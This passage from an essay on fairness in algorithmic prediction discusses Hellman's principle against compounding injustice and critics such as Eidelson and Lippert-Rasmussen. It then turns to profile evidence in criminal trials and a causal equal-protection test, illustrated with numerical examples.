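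Darnell earns little because employers who see his name rarely invite him to an interview, and those who do tend to underrate him. He applies for a mortgage. The lender knows that relying on income excludes many minority applicants, so it uses machine learning to find other predictors and chooses credit history, health and marital status. But injustice may also have shaped these three traits. Low pay may have damaged Darnell's credit, the stress of discrimination may have damaged his health, and men with low salaries are less likely to marry.

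Hellman still wants lenders to look for predictors that don't depend on past injustice, but thinks an algorithm will find them only if its designers require it to. If such predictors exist, this requirement should reduce accuracy only slightly. Hellman would take a large loss of accuracy as a sign that the tool was likely to compound a lot of injustice.

How much the principle demands depends on the opposing reasons. Hellman thinks the insurer should not charge Amy more, and an invented example shows how little this could cost other customers. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 women for $100,000 each. The chance of dying within the year is 0.4% for the 50 who have suffered abuse and 0.2% for the rest. Premiums that just cover the expected claims would be $400 for the 50 women and $200 for the others. If the insurer instead charged everyone $210, it would cover the same claims, and the 50 women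 would each pay $190 less while the others would each pay $10 more.

One insurer can't easily do this alone, though. If a rival offers the other 950 women a premium of $200, they will leave, and the first insurer will collect $210 from each remaining customer but expect to pay $400 in claims for each. Hellman therefore thinks a law binding all insurers may be necessary, and many US states have one.

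In other cases, other considerations outweigh the principle. Some people become abusive partly because they suffered abuse themselves. Leaving such a partner adds to the harm he has already suffered, but Hellman thinks the danger of staying clearly outweighs this. At most, his history might be a reason to give him time to seek help. Hellman concedes that for employers and lenders, the principle may matter only in borderline cases. If a job requires 70 points on a skills test, the principle might help Aliyah if she scores 68, but probably not if she scores 45.

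### Misfortune and uncertain causes

Hellman distinguishes two ways a prediction can depend on injustice. In the direct case, a lender uses sex to predict repayment, and sex predicts repayment because employers underpay women. In the indirect case, the lender ignores sex and uses income, which correlates with sex because of the same underpayment. Hellman thinks both lenders compound the injustice.

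But a correlation across a group doesn't show what happened to any one member. Suppose a lender refuses 100 women because of their low incomes, and 40 of them would have earned enough to qualify if employers had paid women fairly. The lender compounds an injustice by refusing these 40 but may not by refusing the other 60, and it can't tell which women are in which group.

Hellman answers that people must act on the best evidence they have, and that the strength of the reason against an action depends partly on how likely the action is to compound an injustice. On a simple reading, the lender has a reason not to refuse any one of the 100 women, but it is only about 40% as strong as it would be if the lender knew she was a victim. Public policy may require more certainty. Hellman thinks there is good support for the claim that injustice caused many of the correlations between race or sex and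 outcomes such as repayment. Even if women earn less partly because they choose lower-paid fields, injustice may have influenced that choice.

A harder problem arises when a predictive trait results from misfortune rather than injustice. Hellman imagines Brett, whose father and older brother are in prison. Brett commits a crime at 18 and later applies for parole, and data show that people with criminals in the family reoffend more often. If it seems wrong to count Brett's family against him, then perhaps people should avoid compounding misfortune as well as injustice. Hellman leaves this open and defends only the claim about injustice because it seems more certain.

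This modesty creates a problem. Suppose Amy's neighbour has an inherited heart condition and the same chance as Amy of dying within the year. If charging the neighbour $400 seems just as bad as charging Amy $400, the wrong done to Amy can't explain why charging her is bad. Many people do see a difference, but it may come from something other than compounding.

### Acting on an effect of injustice

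Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, agrees that Hellman's cases are troubling but offers other explanations of why. Eidelson mainly disputes the step from Amy to Aliyah, where Hellman moves from using an injustice as a reason to using one of its effects as a reason.

One of Eidelson's examples builds on a case from Hellman, in which a shop is struggling after a robbery when a competitor opens down the street. The competition worsens the harm of the robbery, but Hellman says it compounds the injustice only if the competitor opened because of the robbery or the difficulties it caused. Eidelson then supposes that the competitor is a company that opens a branch wherever there is unmet demand. The robbery has left some demand unmet, so one of its effects is now part of the company's reason for opening there. Eidelson still thinks the shopkeeper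 has no right to be spared the competition. In his view, staying away would be charity, and probably misdirected, since other people need the money more.

The other example concerns early release from prison. Hellman thinks a state has a strong reason not to count a history of childhood abuse against a prisoner, even if it predicts reoffending. Eidelson imagines that the state instead uses a personality test for violent tendencies. One prisoner fails the test but would have passed if he had not been abused as a child. Violent tendencies would be just as relevant in a world without child abuse, and the state has no interest in how he came to have them. Eidelson thinks the state owes him exactly what it owes anyone else who is equally badly off, equally responsible for his situation and equally dangerous.

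Eidelson's explanation is that actors involve themselves in a wrong when they use it as a reason, but not when they use a trait that happens to result from it. Aliyah's employer would want the same skills if every school were excellent. The injustice plays no more part in the employer's reasoning than the robbery does in that of someone who opens a shop because the rent is low, and Hellman doesn't think that person compounds an injustice.

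There is a causal difference between the two cases, which Hellman could use in reply.

```
underfunded school --> poor skills --> employer's rejection

robbery --> shop's losses <-- new competitor <-- low rent
```

Aliyah's schooling helped cause her rejection, since she would probably have got the job if she had gone to a better school. The robbery didn't cause the new competitor to arrive, since the competitor would have come anyway. So injustice explains why the employer burdens Aliyah rather than somebody else, but not why a competitor burdens the shopkeeper.

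This gives Hellman a principled way to draw the line, but it doesn't show that the line matters morally. The prisoner who fails the personality test is in the same position as Aliyah, since the abuse he suffered is a cause of the state's decision. Anyone who shares Eidelson's view of the prisoner needs a further reason to see Aliyah differently. One might be that a prison has to protect people from violence, while an employer could often train someone. But that concerns how strong the opposing reasons are, and Eidelson denies that there is anything for them to outweigh.

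### Concern for the worse off, and exploitation

Eidelson thinks two other concerns account for most of the discomfort. One is what he calls prioritarian regard, a reason not to make things worse for people who are already worse off than others and don't deserve to be. Amy, Aliyah and Darnell are worse off in this way. The concern applies whatever the decision-maker's reasons are, whether the person suffered a wrong or bad luck, and whether or not the new burden is related to the old one, so it already covers Brett and the neighbour with the heart condition.

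A hypothetical case separates this concern from Hellman's. A very rich woman was once cheated out of part of her fortune by her cousin, and a bank now declines to finance her fourth house because she has slightly too little money. The bank has acted on a direct effect of an injustice and made its victim worse off, so it has compounded the injustice. But she is still much better off than almost everyone else, and the bank does not seem to have done anything questionable. Hellman could answer that the bank has a reason not to compound the injustice, but a weak one because the harm is small. She may be right, but it would be simpler to say that the other cases are troubling because the victims are so badly off.

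The other concern, which Eidelson takes from the legal scholar Patrick Shin, is exploitation. Shin objects to employers using race or sex as a statistical sign of ability, even when the statistics are correct, because they profit from the injustice that produced the correlation. According to Eidelson, this is wrong because of the attitude it expresses. An insurer that treats abuse as one more variable may seem to accept the abuse, especially to women who already suspect that powerful people don't take domestic violence seriously.

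Eidelson supports this with the example of a wealthy Black woman who recently immigrated from Africa and has suffered little racial injustice. She misses out on an opportunity because of a generalisation about Black candidates that is accurate only because of injustice to other people. The decision doesn't deepen any injustice she has suffered, so it doesn't compound injustice in Hellman's sense. Eidelson finds it just as troubling as Hellman's cases, and concludes that the problem is making use of an injustice rather than adding to its victim's harm.

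The example shows that decisions can be wrong without compounding an injustice, but Hellman never denied this. Hellman thinks discrimination can be wrong for several reasons, and that explicitly classifying people by race or sex is especially likely to demean them. That could explain why the treatment of the immigrant is wrong. The prisoner and the robbed shopkeeper are a bigger problem for Hellman's view, because it seems that a decision-maker may disadvantage these victims on the basis of an injustice's effects without wronging them.

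In a reply in the same journal, Hellman accepts that inequality along racial lines does harm and that people should avoid entrenching it, but denies that this fully explains the unease about algorithmic predictions. As Eidelson reports, Hellman maintains that compounding an injustice is wrong regardless of what doing so expresses, and suggests that the two of them may have different intuitions. Eidelson responds that readers should examine their intuitions about general principles as well as particular cases. Feeling that Aliyah has a complaint isn't enough if one can't also accept, on reflection, that an employer becomes involved in an injustice by wanting skills that a victim lacks.

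### Lippert-Rasmussen's alternatives

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen has made related objections in two papers. *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?* argues that a different duty explains the intuitions better, a duty not to do further harm to anyone whom injustice has already left worse off. A duty not to implicate oneself in injustice may also help explain them.

This duty is limited to people who are unjustly worse off, unlike Eidelson's prioritarian concern. It also doesn't require any link between the old injustice and the new harm, which Hellman's principle does require. Suppose a city draws lots to decide where to build a noisy road, and the road ends up outside Aliyah's home. The city hasn't compounded the injustice in her schooling, because her schooling didn't affect where the road went. But it has harmed someone who was already unjustly worse off, and Lippert-Rasmussen's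 duty counts against that.

In *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, Lippert-Rasmussen adds a "proportionality duty", which Holm and Lippert-Rasmussen (2023) describe in *Discrimination, Fairness, and the Use of Algorithms* as a duty not to disproportionately disadvantage a group that is already unjustly disadvantaged. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks the duty not to compound injustice gets some of its appeal from the proportionality duty. The most important objection is that people can compound injustice without disrespecting anyone, and that in such cases the proportionality duty fully explains anything wrong with what they do.

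For example, a lender might campaign against discrimination in hiring, tell Darnell honestly that it regrets his situation, and turn him down only because he can't afford the repayments. Such a lender would compound the injustice without disrespecting him. On Lippert-Rasmussen's view, its decision is wrong only if its refusals place too great a burden on a group that is already unjustly disadvantaged. If they do, the remedy is to reduce the total burden on that group, regardless of which members have low incomes because of discrimination.

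Lippert-Rasmussen also points out that decisions made with the help of algorithms rarely violate some versions of the duty not to compound injustice. One version, for example, covers only people who use the injustice itself as a reason. A lender who relies on software would rarely violate it, because the software normally contains Darnell's income but not the names of the employers who turned him away. Hellman avoids this result by including direct effects, which is the step that Eidelson rejects.

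A fair test of whether compounding matters in itself would keep everything else the same. Suppose Aliyah competes for a job with a man who is as poor as she is because a landlord cheated him. Both lack the right skills, Aliyah because of her school and the man because he has little talent for the work. Both are unjustly badly off, and neither is to blame for failing the employer's test. Hellman's principle gives the employer an extra reason not to reject Aliyah, while a duty not to harm the unjustly worse off applies equally to both.

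It isn't obvious that Aliyah has the stronger claim. People who think so may be assuming that she would learn quickly if given the chance, which is an ordinary reason to hire her. Without that assumption, the remaining difference seems small. So the alternatives probably explain most of the force of Hellman's cases, though they don't prove that the history of a trait doesn't matter.

### Evidence that depends on injustice

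In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) try to narrow Hellman's principle while keeping history relevant. They object that the principle treats very different kinds of evidence alike. They compare two systems for deciding where to send the police. One forecasts crime from historical records, and the other uses cameras, spread evenly across a city, to locate suspects after someone reports a violent crime. Segregation and a lack of investment have raised crime rates in minority neighbourhoods, so both systems send more police there and expose innocent residents to more stops and searches. Both therefore compound injustice, but the forecasts seem more unfair than the cameras.

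They explain the difference by how each kind of evidence depends on injustice. They propose asking whether the evidence would still have probative value in a nearby world without the relevant injustice. A camera would still show who was at the scene. But if nobody had segregated the city or denied some neighbourhoods investment, crime would probably be spread more evenly, and its past locations would be a poor guide to its future ones. Records of thefts at a busy station pass the test, because crowds attract pickpockets in a just society too. If evidence fails the test, they advise more caution about using it to punish or restrict people.

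Loi and colleagues apply the same test to a hospital that has to ration a drug. Suppose the drug works less well in patients with type 2 diabetes, which some patients have partly because of injustice. The drug would still work less well in diabetic patients in a just world, so diabetes passes the test. Low income also predicts poor results, but only because poorer patients have trouble getting to appointments or storing the medicine. Income fails the test because it would no longer predict poor results if everyone had equal access to care. Loi and colleagues accept that refusing the drug compounds injustice in both cases, but they consider refusal harder to defend when it is based on income. The hospital could help poorer patients with transport or housing, but no such help would make the drug work better in someone with diabetes.

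This test is close to a distinction Eidelson already made. He thinks the charge of exploiting injustice loses its force when a criterion, such as the personality test, would be equally useful without the injustice. By this standard, the charge has little force against Aliyah's employer, since skills predict good work in any society. The same is probably true of the lender that relies on Darnell's income, because people with less money find it harder to repay a loan whatever made them poor. If applied consistently, the test therefore removes the special objection from two of Hellman's three main cases.

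It can also be hard to know whether a trait passes the test. Eidelson thinks that criminal history would surely predict reoffending even if injustice did not affect who has a criminal record. Loi and colleagues think that the correlation between past convictions and future crime could well disappear in a society without racial discrimination. Eidelson's guess seems more plausible, since some people would presumably be more inclined to crime than others in any society. But the correlation might be much weaker. If people who reoffend are four times as likely to have a record today, and would be only twice as likely in a just society, it is unclear whether a record passes, because the test allows only a yes or no and injustice may explain only part of the correlation.

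A more useful part of their proposal concerns how the evidence is used. If injustice has given members of a minority a higher risk of diabetes, that risk is a reason to offer them preventive care, and the injustice makes the reason stronger. A city can respond to records of past crime with better street lighting instead of more searches. These uses are consistent with Hellman's principle, because helping a victim doesn't make the harm worse. An unjustly caused trait can therefore be a good reason to help someone even when it is a bad reason to burden them.

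### Patterned inequality

Eidelson bases his own account on "patterned inequality", without any appeal to history. He uses the term to mean that the members of a socially salient group, such as a race or a sex, are disproportionately among the worse off. He argues that such a pattern causes more harm than an equally large inequality that does not follow group lines.

One reason is that it produces self-confirming stereotypes. If fewer members of a group have a skill, employers will treat membership as a sign of lacking it. Members who expect to be turned down have less reason to learn the skill, so the gap persists. Segregation makes this worse, because people find jobs and other opportunities through their neighbours and relatives, and one person's bad luck harms others nearby. Stigma then affects how the rest of society responds. Eidelson contrasts the punitive reaction to crack cocaine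 in Black communities with the more sympathetic reaction to opioids in white ones.

Accurate selection keeps the pattern going. Eidelson stresses that this would be true even if an employer knew exactly who would do the job best, because people who have had fewer opportunities will, on average, perform less well. Real predictions are less certain, which usually makes the result even more unequal.

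Suppose 500 people from an advantaged group and 500 from a disadvantaged group apply for jobs. In each group, 60% of those with a degree would do well, compared with 10% of those without one.

| | With a degree | Of these, would do well | Without a degree | Of these, would do well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged group | 300 | 180 | 200 | 20 |
| Disadvantaged group | 100 | 60 | 400 | 40 |

Of the 300 people who would do well, 100 (33%) are from the disadvantaged group. But an employer who hires only people with degrees will draw 25% of its staff from that group. Forty of the disadvantaged group's 100 good workers have no degree, compared with 20 of the advantaged group's 200, so the employer overlooks good workers from the disadvantaged group at four times the rate.

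The objection to such an employer is that its hiring helps maintain a harmful pattern. The objection would be just as strong if the pattern had come about innocently, and it involves no claim that the employer wrongs the people it rejects. Eidelson thinks members of certain groups should have special protection because improving their position would help break up the pattern, not because they deserve help more than others who are equally badly off.

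This avoids the difficult question of how an employer becomes involved in someone else's injustice, but it also means that the complaint is no longer mainly Aliyah's. She might say that the employer should have taken account of what happened to her. On Eidelson's account, the reason to hire her is mostly the effects on other people, and it would be the same if she had gone to an excellent school and not worked very hard. Concern for the worse off can give her a more personal claim, but Eidelson assigns it only a supporting role. That concern doesn't explain why the law protects particular groups, and an employer might do more for the worst off by hiring purely on merit and giving the savings to people who would never qualify for the job.

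### Cases that divide the two accounts

The accounts usually condemn the same decisions, since injustice produced most of the patterns involved. They differ where a pattern has an innocent cause. Suppose an employer in a traditionally male field sets a minimum height that the job doesn't require. The rule excludes far more women than men, and so helps to keep women out of the field. Eidelson's account counts against the rule, but Hellman's principle does not, because women's shorter average height isn't the result of injustice. Hellman accepts that not all indirect discrimination compounds injustice.

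They can also differ on whether to relax a rule. Eidelson imagines a bank whose careful lending criteria exclude most Black applicants. Suppose looser criteria would give loans to another 100 people whom job discrimination has left poor. Sixty would default and end up worse off than if they had never borrowed, while 40 would repay and own a home. If the 60 defaults would entrench racial inequality more than the 40 repaid loans would reduce it, Eidelson's account favours the strict criteria.

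On Hellman's principle, refusing the 60 doesn't deepen their harm, since the loans would have hurt them, but refusing the other 40 does deepen theirs, and discrimination is partly to blame for each of those refusals. The bank can't tell the two groups apart, so the risk of ruining more people than it helps may well outweigh the reason to lend. There would still be a reason to lend, though, which Eidelson's account leaves out.

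Hellman's principle and Eidelson's account also differ in the earlier valley example, where a government seized farms, many of the dispossessed families adopted a minority faith, and a lender now refuses everyone who is poor. Hellman's principle supports an objection on behalf of descendants whom the seizure left poor, whether or not they belong to the faith. If people in that society pay attention to religion but not to descent from the valley, Eidelson's account supports an objection on behalf of members of the faith, including those whose families lost nothing.

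Someone can accept both accounts, and a lender could have reasons of both kinds, but the accounts require different evidence. To apply Hellman's principle, the lender has to know something about the past, while to apply Eidelson's account, the lender has to forecast how a change in lending would affect the pattern. That forecast can be wrong too, as the example of the bank suggests.

### The objection that society is at fault

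Someone might accept that Aliyah and Darnell are victims of injustice but deny that this is a reason to fault the classifier. The state underfunded the school, and other employers discriminated. The classifier only measures the results, so people should repair the schools and punish the employers. Hinsch holds a version of this view, on which a prediction can be procedurally fair even if the burdens it leads to are unjust. A single refused loan also makes almost no difference to a country's inequality, and many individually harmless decisions can add up to an unjust result without anyone having acted wrongly.

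Hellman replies that decision-makers are responsible for what they do in the face of an injustice, even if they didn't cause it. Amy's insurer chose to base its prices on the abuse, so it is not a bystander. This is a good answer in Amy's case but a weaker one in Aliyah's, where it relies on the disputed claim that an employer who acts on an effect of injustice becomes involved in the injustice.

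For Eidelson, if accurate selection sustains a harmful pattern, that is a reason to select differently, whether or not the classifier is at fault. A factory likewise has a reason to reduce its smoke even if most of the pollution comes from elsewhere. The small effect of each decision is less of a problem for this argument when it is applied to large institutions, since a bank's lending rule or a widely used risk tool governs many thousands of decisions.

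Other philosophers deny that one can judge a procedure apart from the society that uses it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar and Stone argue that some reasons to care about a model's unequal performance depend on facts about the society where it operates.

According to the encyclopedia, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach make similar arguments. They start from structural injustice, the harm that institutions and social practices do to whole groups by placing them in worse social positions. They argue that procedural justice itself requires designers to take information about this harm into account, and requires people who use predictions not to form beliefs and intervene too quickly when the evidence is uncertain and the moral stakes are high. For example, a judge who sees a high risk score should ask what policing and poverty contributed to it before treating the defendant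 as dangerous.

This reply locates a fault in the decision-maker, so it answers the objection directly. It works best when a prediction is doubtful. But Darnell's lender may have excellent evidence that people in his position often default, and may have thought about it carefully. The lender then hasn't been hasty, and any complaint against it must rest on Hellman's principle, concern for the worse off, or the effects on patterned inequality.

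The objection also does not account for how much a prediction's fairness depends on the response to it. According to the encyclopedia, mistakenly flagging more Black than white prisoners as high risk seems unfair if it leads to longer imprisonment, but not if it leads to useful services. The society and the software are the same in both cases, so neither alone can explain the difference. The people who decide how to respond to a high score are partly responsible for the result.

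The objection is more convincing about who should pay. A lender that approves Darnell's mortgage takes on a risk that employers created, and a small lender that approved every applicant like him might not survive. This is a good reason to share the cost through taxes or a rule that binds all lenders, as with the $10 that other customers would pay to keep Amy's premium down. It is a much weaker reason to leave the whole cost with Darnell, who did even less than the lender to create the risk.

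## Evidence that precedes the outcome and evidence produced by it

Darnell's lender has to judge him by his circumstances because he has not yet repaid or defaulted on the loan. By the time a criminal court hears a case, the crime has already happened, so the court can look for evidence the crime produced, such as fingerprints, injuries and witnesses, instead of asking what sort of person tends to commit crimes. Courts generally prefer evidence produced by the crime, and their reasons are relevant to whether income and childhood violence are fair evidence of guilt.

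### Profile evidence and the rules against it

In 1992 a package of raw opium arrived at the Minneapolis flat of two brothers of Hmong ancestry. At their trial, an expert testified that 95% of opium smuggling cases in the area involved Hmong people, who made up 6% of the population, so Hmong ancestry was about 16 times as common among smugglers as in the population. If the package alone made the brothers' guilt 50% probable, adding their ancestry would raise it to about 94%. The jury convicted them, but an appeals court reversed the convictions because the prosecution had invited jurors to weigh the brothers' "racial and cultural background".

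Di Bello and O'Neil (2020) use this case to introduce profile evidence in *Profile Evidence, Fairness, and the Risks of Mistaken Convictions*. They define it as a reliable, non-accidental correlation between a property and a type of crime, which a prosecutor uses against a defendant who has the property. The property might be an earlier burglary conviction, or a broken home combined with drug addiction and unemployment. The court that relies on income and childhood violence also uses profile evidence.

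American courts exclude much evidence of a defendant's character and earlier crimes. Federal Rule of Evidence 404 bars such evidence when it is used to show that the defendant acted in character on the occasion in question. The same earlier crime may be admissible for another purpose, such as showing a motive. A prosecutor can't argue that a man probably burgled this house because he has burgled others, but may be able to show that the same unusual home-made tool opened this house and one he burgled earlier. Defendants have more freedom to present evidence of their own good character.

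A common defence of such rules is that jurors give a criminal record too much weight, or convict people for who they are. Di Bello and O'Neil accept that this may explain some of the resistance to profile evidence, but not all of it. Even if jurors gave the expert's figures the right weight, using them against the brothers would still seem wrong.

Perhaps a profile deserves no weight at trial. In *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence*, Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026) argue that a profile supports only the generic hypothesis that a defendant commits this type of crime at some time, whereas a trial concerns one crime at one time and place. Their example divides burglaries into four equally common types. Burglars with previous convictions commit 40% of those in wealthy areas by day, 70% in wealthy areas at night, 90% in poor areas by day and 95% in poor areas at night, for an average of 74%.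 If 1% of the population has previous convictions, having them multiplies the odds that a person committed some burglary by about 74, but multiplies the odds for a daytime burglary in a wealthy area by only 40. They conclude that nobody can say how much weight the record deserves without knowing which type of burglary is on trial.

The example doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The record multiplies the odds of guilt by at least 40 whichever type the burglary belongs to, so jurors know that its value is high even if they don't know the exact figure. Di Bello and O'Neil describe a case that supports the same point. Other evidence shows that one of two people committed a violent crime and makes each equally likely to be guilty, but only one of them fits a profile that makes violence 200 times more likely. It would be strange to still think they are equally likely to be guilty.

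The argument is stronger against weak predictors. If low income doubles the odds of theft in general, it may still be no evidence that someone embezzled from a bank, since few poor people have the opportunity. So the court that relies on income may be wrong about its relevance to some crimes. But income will be relevant to many others, and the objection to using it in those cases must have some other basis.

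### Causal connection and sensitivity

A probability can be high enough for a verdict and still seem the wrong sort of reason for one. Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, imagines that a taxi forces Mrs Smith off the road at night. She can't see its colour, but Red Cab operated six out of ten taxis in town and Green Cab the rest, so it is 60% probable that Red Cab is responsible. Civil courts usually require only that a claim be more than 50% probable, yet most people are uncomfortable about making Red Cab pay.

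Thomson thinks the case against Red Cab lacks individualized evidence, which is evidence with an appropriate causal connection to the fact in dispute. If a witness said the taxi looked red, its being red would explain why the witness thought so. If Red Cab had given its drivers a party that turned into a drunken brawl, the party would explain why one of its taxis was weaving across the road. Red Cab's share of the taxis doesn't explain the accident or result from it.

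According to Thomson, this matters because a jury that relied on the share of taxis would be right only by luck. She thinks it is plausibly unjust to impose liability without facts that guarantee the verdict is true, as a cause guarantees its effect. Jurors can never be certain that they have such a guarantee, but a criminal trial requires them to be surer of it than a civil one does.

Thomson's account doesn't clearly rule out income or childhood violence as evidence. If poverty led a defendant to steal, it helps to explain the theft, just as the party would help to explain the accident. One difference is that the party took place on the evening of the accident and involved the drivers on the road, while a defendant may have been poor for years without stealing anything. Di Bello and colleagues emphasise this kind of specificity in their paper on profiling. They point out that courts accept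 motive evidence, which also precedes the crime, because it concerns the particular crime and victim.

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) offer a different explanation in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*. They compare two pieces of evidence that a bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company: a 70% reliable witness's identification of it, and figures showing that the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. Only the belief based on the witness is sensitive, because if the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably not have identified it as a Blue Bus, but the Blue Bus Company would still own 70% of the buses.

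Enoch and colleagues think sensitivity helps explain when people have knowledge, but deny that courts should value knowledge for its own sake. They ask readers to choose a legal system for their children. One convicts only on evidence of the better kind, while the other makes fewer mistakes and so convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first system would be a kind of fetishism. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend this scepticism against Michael Pardo, who argues that the law should care about a related property called safety.

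Their own reason for distrusting statistical evidence is practical. A profile counts against people whether or not they commit the crime, so it weakens their incentive to obey the law. Di Bello and O'Neil reply that a profile is rarely enough to convict anyone, so most of the incentive remains. They add that the state owes deterrence to the general public, so a loss of deterrence wouldn't explain why the defendant has been wronged.

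Sensitivity also doesn't match what courts do. If a man who had quarrelled with a murder victim were innocent, the quarrel would still have happened. Motive evidence is therefore as insensitive as a profile, but courts routinely admit it.

### Unequal risks of wrongful conviction

Di Bello and O'Neil look for an explanation that would give the defendant grounds for complaint, and they start from an imaginary policy. Guilty people without a college degree reoffend more often than graduates, so mistakenly acquitting them leads to more crime. To save costs, a state could give defendants without a degree a jury of six and graduates a jury of twelve, making the first group easier to convict. Even if their risk of wrongful conviction were not excessive, innocent people without a degree could object that it was higher than that of innocent graduates.

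From this they infer that innocent defendants have a right to equal protection, meaning a right not to face a higher risk of mistaken conviction than other innocent defendants on comparably serious charges. They assess the risk from the position of lawmakers, who know what types of people there are but not who will become a defendant or what crimes will occur. From that position, anyone might match a DNA sample by coincidence, or turn out to have quarrelled with someone who is later murdered. But admitting a past burglary conviction as evidence raises the risk only for innocent people who have one.

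If a burglary conviction is strong evidence, even jurors who weigh it correctly will convict more innocent people who have one. Evidence in a defendant's favour also creates inequality, because a statistic about graduates could help an innocent graduate but not other innocent people. Di Bello and O'Neil think courts should perhaps admit favourable evidence anyway, because excluding it would make some innocent people less safe without making anyone safer.

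This explains better than the other accounts why the defendant has a complaint. But the right isn't specific to discrimination. It protects a former burglar as much as someone who is poor because employers rejected his parents, and it would protect people with a gene variant linked to aggression. Di Bello and O'Neil accept this, and argue that even people who chose to commit an earlier crime shouldn't face extra risk after they have been punished for it. In later work, Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi limit the right to protected characteristics such as race, and ask whether the characteristic causes the extra risk.

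### Causes and traces of a crime

That later work relies on a distinction between predictive and diagnostic evidence. Predictive evidence precedes the outcome and may contribute to it, as poverty may contribute to crime. Diagnostic evidence results from the outcome, such as a bullet or a fingerprint that the offender leaves behind.

```
Predictive:   minority status --> low income --> crime
                                  low income --> verdict

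Diagnostic:   minority status --> low income --> crime --> bullet --> verdict
```

The arrows show why a court has reason to prefer diagnostic evidence. If someone had prevented the crime, the bullet would not have been there, but the defendant's income would have been the same, and so would a verdict based on it. Di Bello and colleagues describe such a predictor as unresponsive to the outcome. A system that relied on income alone would expose a person to the same risk of conviction whether an intervention made them innocent or guilty.

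The two kinds of evidence also differ in fairness. In the lower diagram, discrimination reduces the incomes of minority members, which makes some of them more likely to commit crimes and therefore to be convicted. But once we fix whether someone is guilty, their minority status has no further effect on the verdict, so an innocent member of the minority is no more likely to be convicted than an innocent member of the majority. This suggests a diagnostic fairness principle: a court treats groups fairly if it relies on evidence that the crime produced and not on traits that came before it.

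The principle is attractive but too simple. Suppose some witnesses come forward only when they think they saw a Black person commit a crime. They identify 80% of guilty Black defendants, mistakenly identify 5% of innocent ones, and never testify against white defendants. Their testimony is diagnostic, because the crime caused it, and it is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 16. Yet, like a profile, it can incriminate only one group, so innocent Black defendants face a risk that innocent white defendants don't. Jurors can't remove this inequality by weighing the testimony correctly, because it deserves considerable weight.

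Segregation can have a similar effect even if witnesses aren't prejudiced. If innocent Black people more often live near crime scenes, witnesses will more often see them there and mistake them for the offender. Suppose witnesses identify 80% of guilty defendants in both groups, but 4% of innocent Black defendants and 2% of innocent white defendants. The likelihood ratio is then 20 for Black defendants and 40 for white defendants. Di Bello and O'Neil think jurors should give less weight to testimony that is more likely to be mistaken, and that this will offset the higher risk of misidentification.

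Accurate weights equalize the risks if testimony adds to the chance of conviction in proportion to its likelihood ratio, since 4% times 20 equals 2% times 40. But they may not if jurors convict whenever guilt is probable enough. If the other evidence makes guilt 50% probable, an identification raises the probability to 95.2% for a Black defendant and 97.6% for a white one. With a threshold of 95%, jurors convict everyone a witness identifies, and innocent Black defendants still face twice the risk. With a threshold of 97%, jurors convict only white defendants, which reverses the inequality.

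Matching a defendant's shoe size to a footprint creates inequality even if nobody has acted unjustly. The burglar makes the print during the burglary, but the defendant's feet were the same size beforehand. Suppose 90% of burglars are men, 80% of men and 10% of women have large feet, and the police can tell only whether a print is large or small. About 73% of burglars then leave a large print, and an innocent man's feet match the burglar's print 64% of the time, compared with 32% for an innocent woman.

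A large footprint should carry very little weight, since a match multiplies the odds of the defendant's guilt by only 1.4, compared with 3.7 for a small one. But if a match led a jury to convict an innocent man, he could object that he would have been less likely to match if he were a woman. His complaint seems weaker than that of someone who was near a crime scene because of segregation, since his large feet aren't the result of a wrong done to him. Still, a court can't assume that evidence carries equal risks for everyone just because the crime produced part of it.

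### The causal equal protection principle

Di Bello and colleagues therefore apply their test to the risk of error and not to the type of evidence. Causal equal protection requires that people not face a greater risk of misclassification because of a protected characteristic. For innocent people, the requirement is

P(C = 1 | do(Y = 0, A = 1)) = P(C = 1 | do(Y = 0, A = 0))

P is probability. C is the classification, which is 1 if the system convicts or flags the person and 0 if it doesn't. A is the protected characteristic, here 1 for the minority and 0 for the majority. Y is the outcome, 1 for guilty and 0 for innocent. As before, "do" means setting a variable by intervention, and here it sets two at once. The left side is the risk that the system flags someone if we make them both innocent and a member of the minority. The right side is the same risk if we make them a member of the majority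 instead. A matching equation, with C = 0 and Y = 1, covers guilty people whom the system misses.

This test differs from counterfactual fairness because it sets Y. Counterfactual fairness counts every influence of the characteristic on the decision, whereas this test allows the characteristic to influence the decision through the outcome. If discrimination leads more members of a minority to commit crimes, a court may convict more of them, provided that it doesn't put innocent members at greater risk of conviction.

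A numerical example shows how this test differs from the statistical ones. Consider 1,000 members of a minority and 1,000 of the majority. Because of discrimination, half of the minority have a low income, compared with a fifth of the majority. In both groups, 30% of people with a low income and 10% of everyone else offend. A system flags everyone with a low income.

In the minority, the system flags 500 people, of whom 150 offended and 350 did not. In the majority, it flags 200 people, of whom 60 offended and 140 did not. Its positive predictive value is therefore 30% in both groups. But the minority has 800 innocent members and the majority has 860, so the false positive rate is 44% in the minority and 16% in the majority.

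To apply causal equal protection, we imagine making people innocent without changing their income. Half of the minority and a fifth of the majority would still have a low income. The interventional risks are therefore 50% and 20%, so the system fails the test.

The evidence could instead be a test for traces of the crime that flags 90% of guilty people and 2% of innocent people in both groups. The interventional risk for an innocent person is then 2% in each group, so the test meets the requirement of equal risk. It still flags more people in the minority, about 196 compared with 143, because more of them offended.

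The income-based system could also pass if it flagged only 40% of low-income minority members, chosen by lottery. The risk for an innocent minority member would then be 40% of 50%, or 20%, the same as for the majority. The table compares the three systems.

| System and group | Flagged people who are guilty | False positive rate | Risk if made innocent | Offenders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, minority | 30% | 44% | 50% | 150 of 200 (75%) |
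| Low income, majority | 30% | 16% | 20% | 60 of 140 (43%) |
| Trace test, minority | 92% | 2% | 2% | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Trace test, majority | 88% | 2% | 2% | 126 of 140 (90%) |
| Lottery, minority | 30% | 17.5% | 20% | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Lottery, majority | 30% | 16.3% | 20% | 60 of 140 (43%) |

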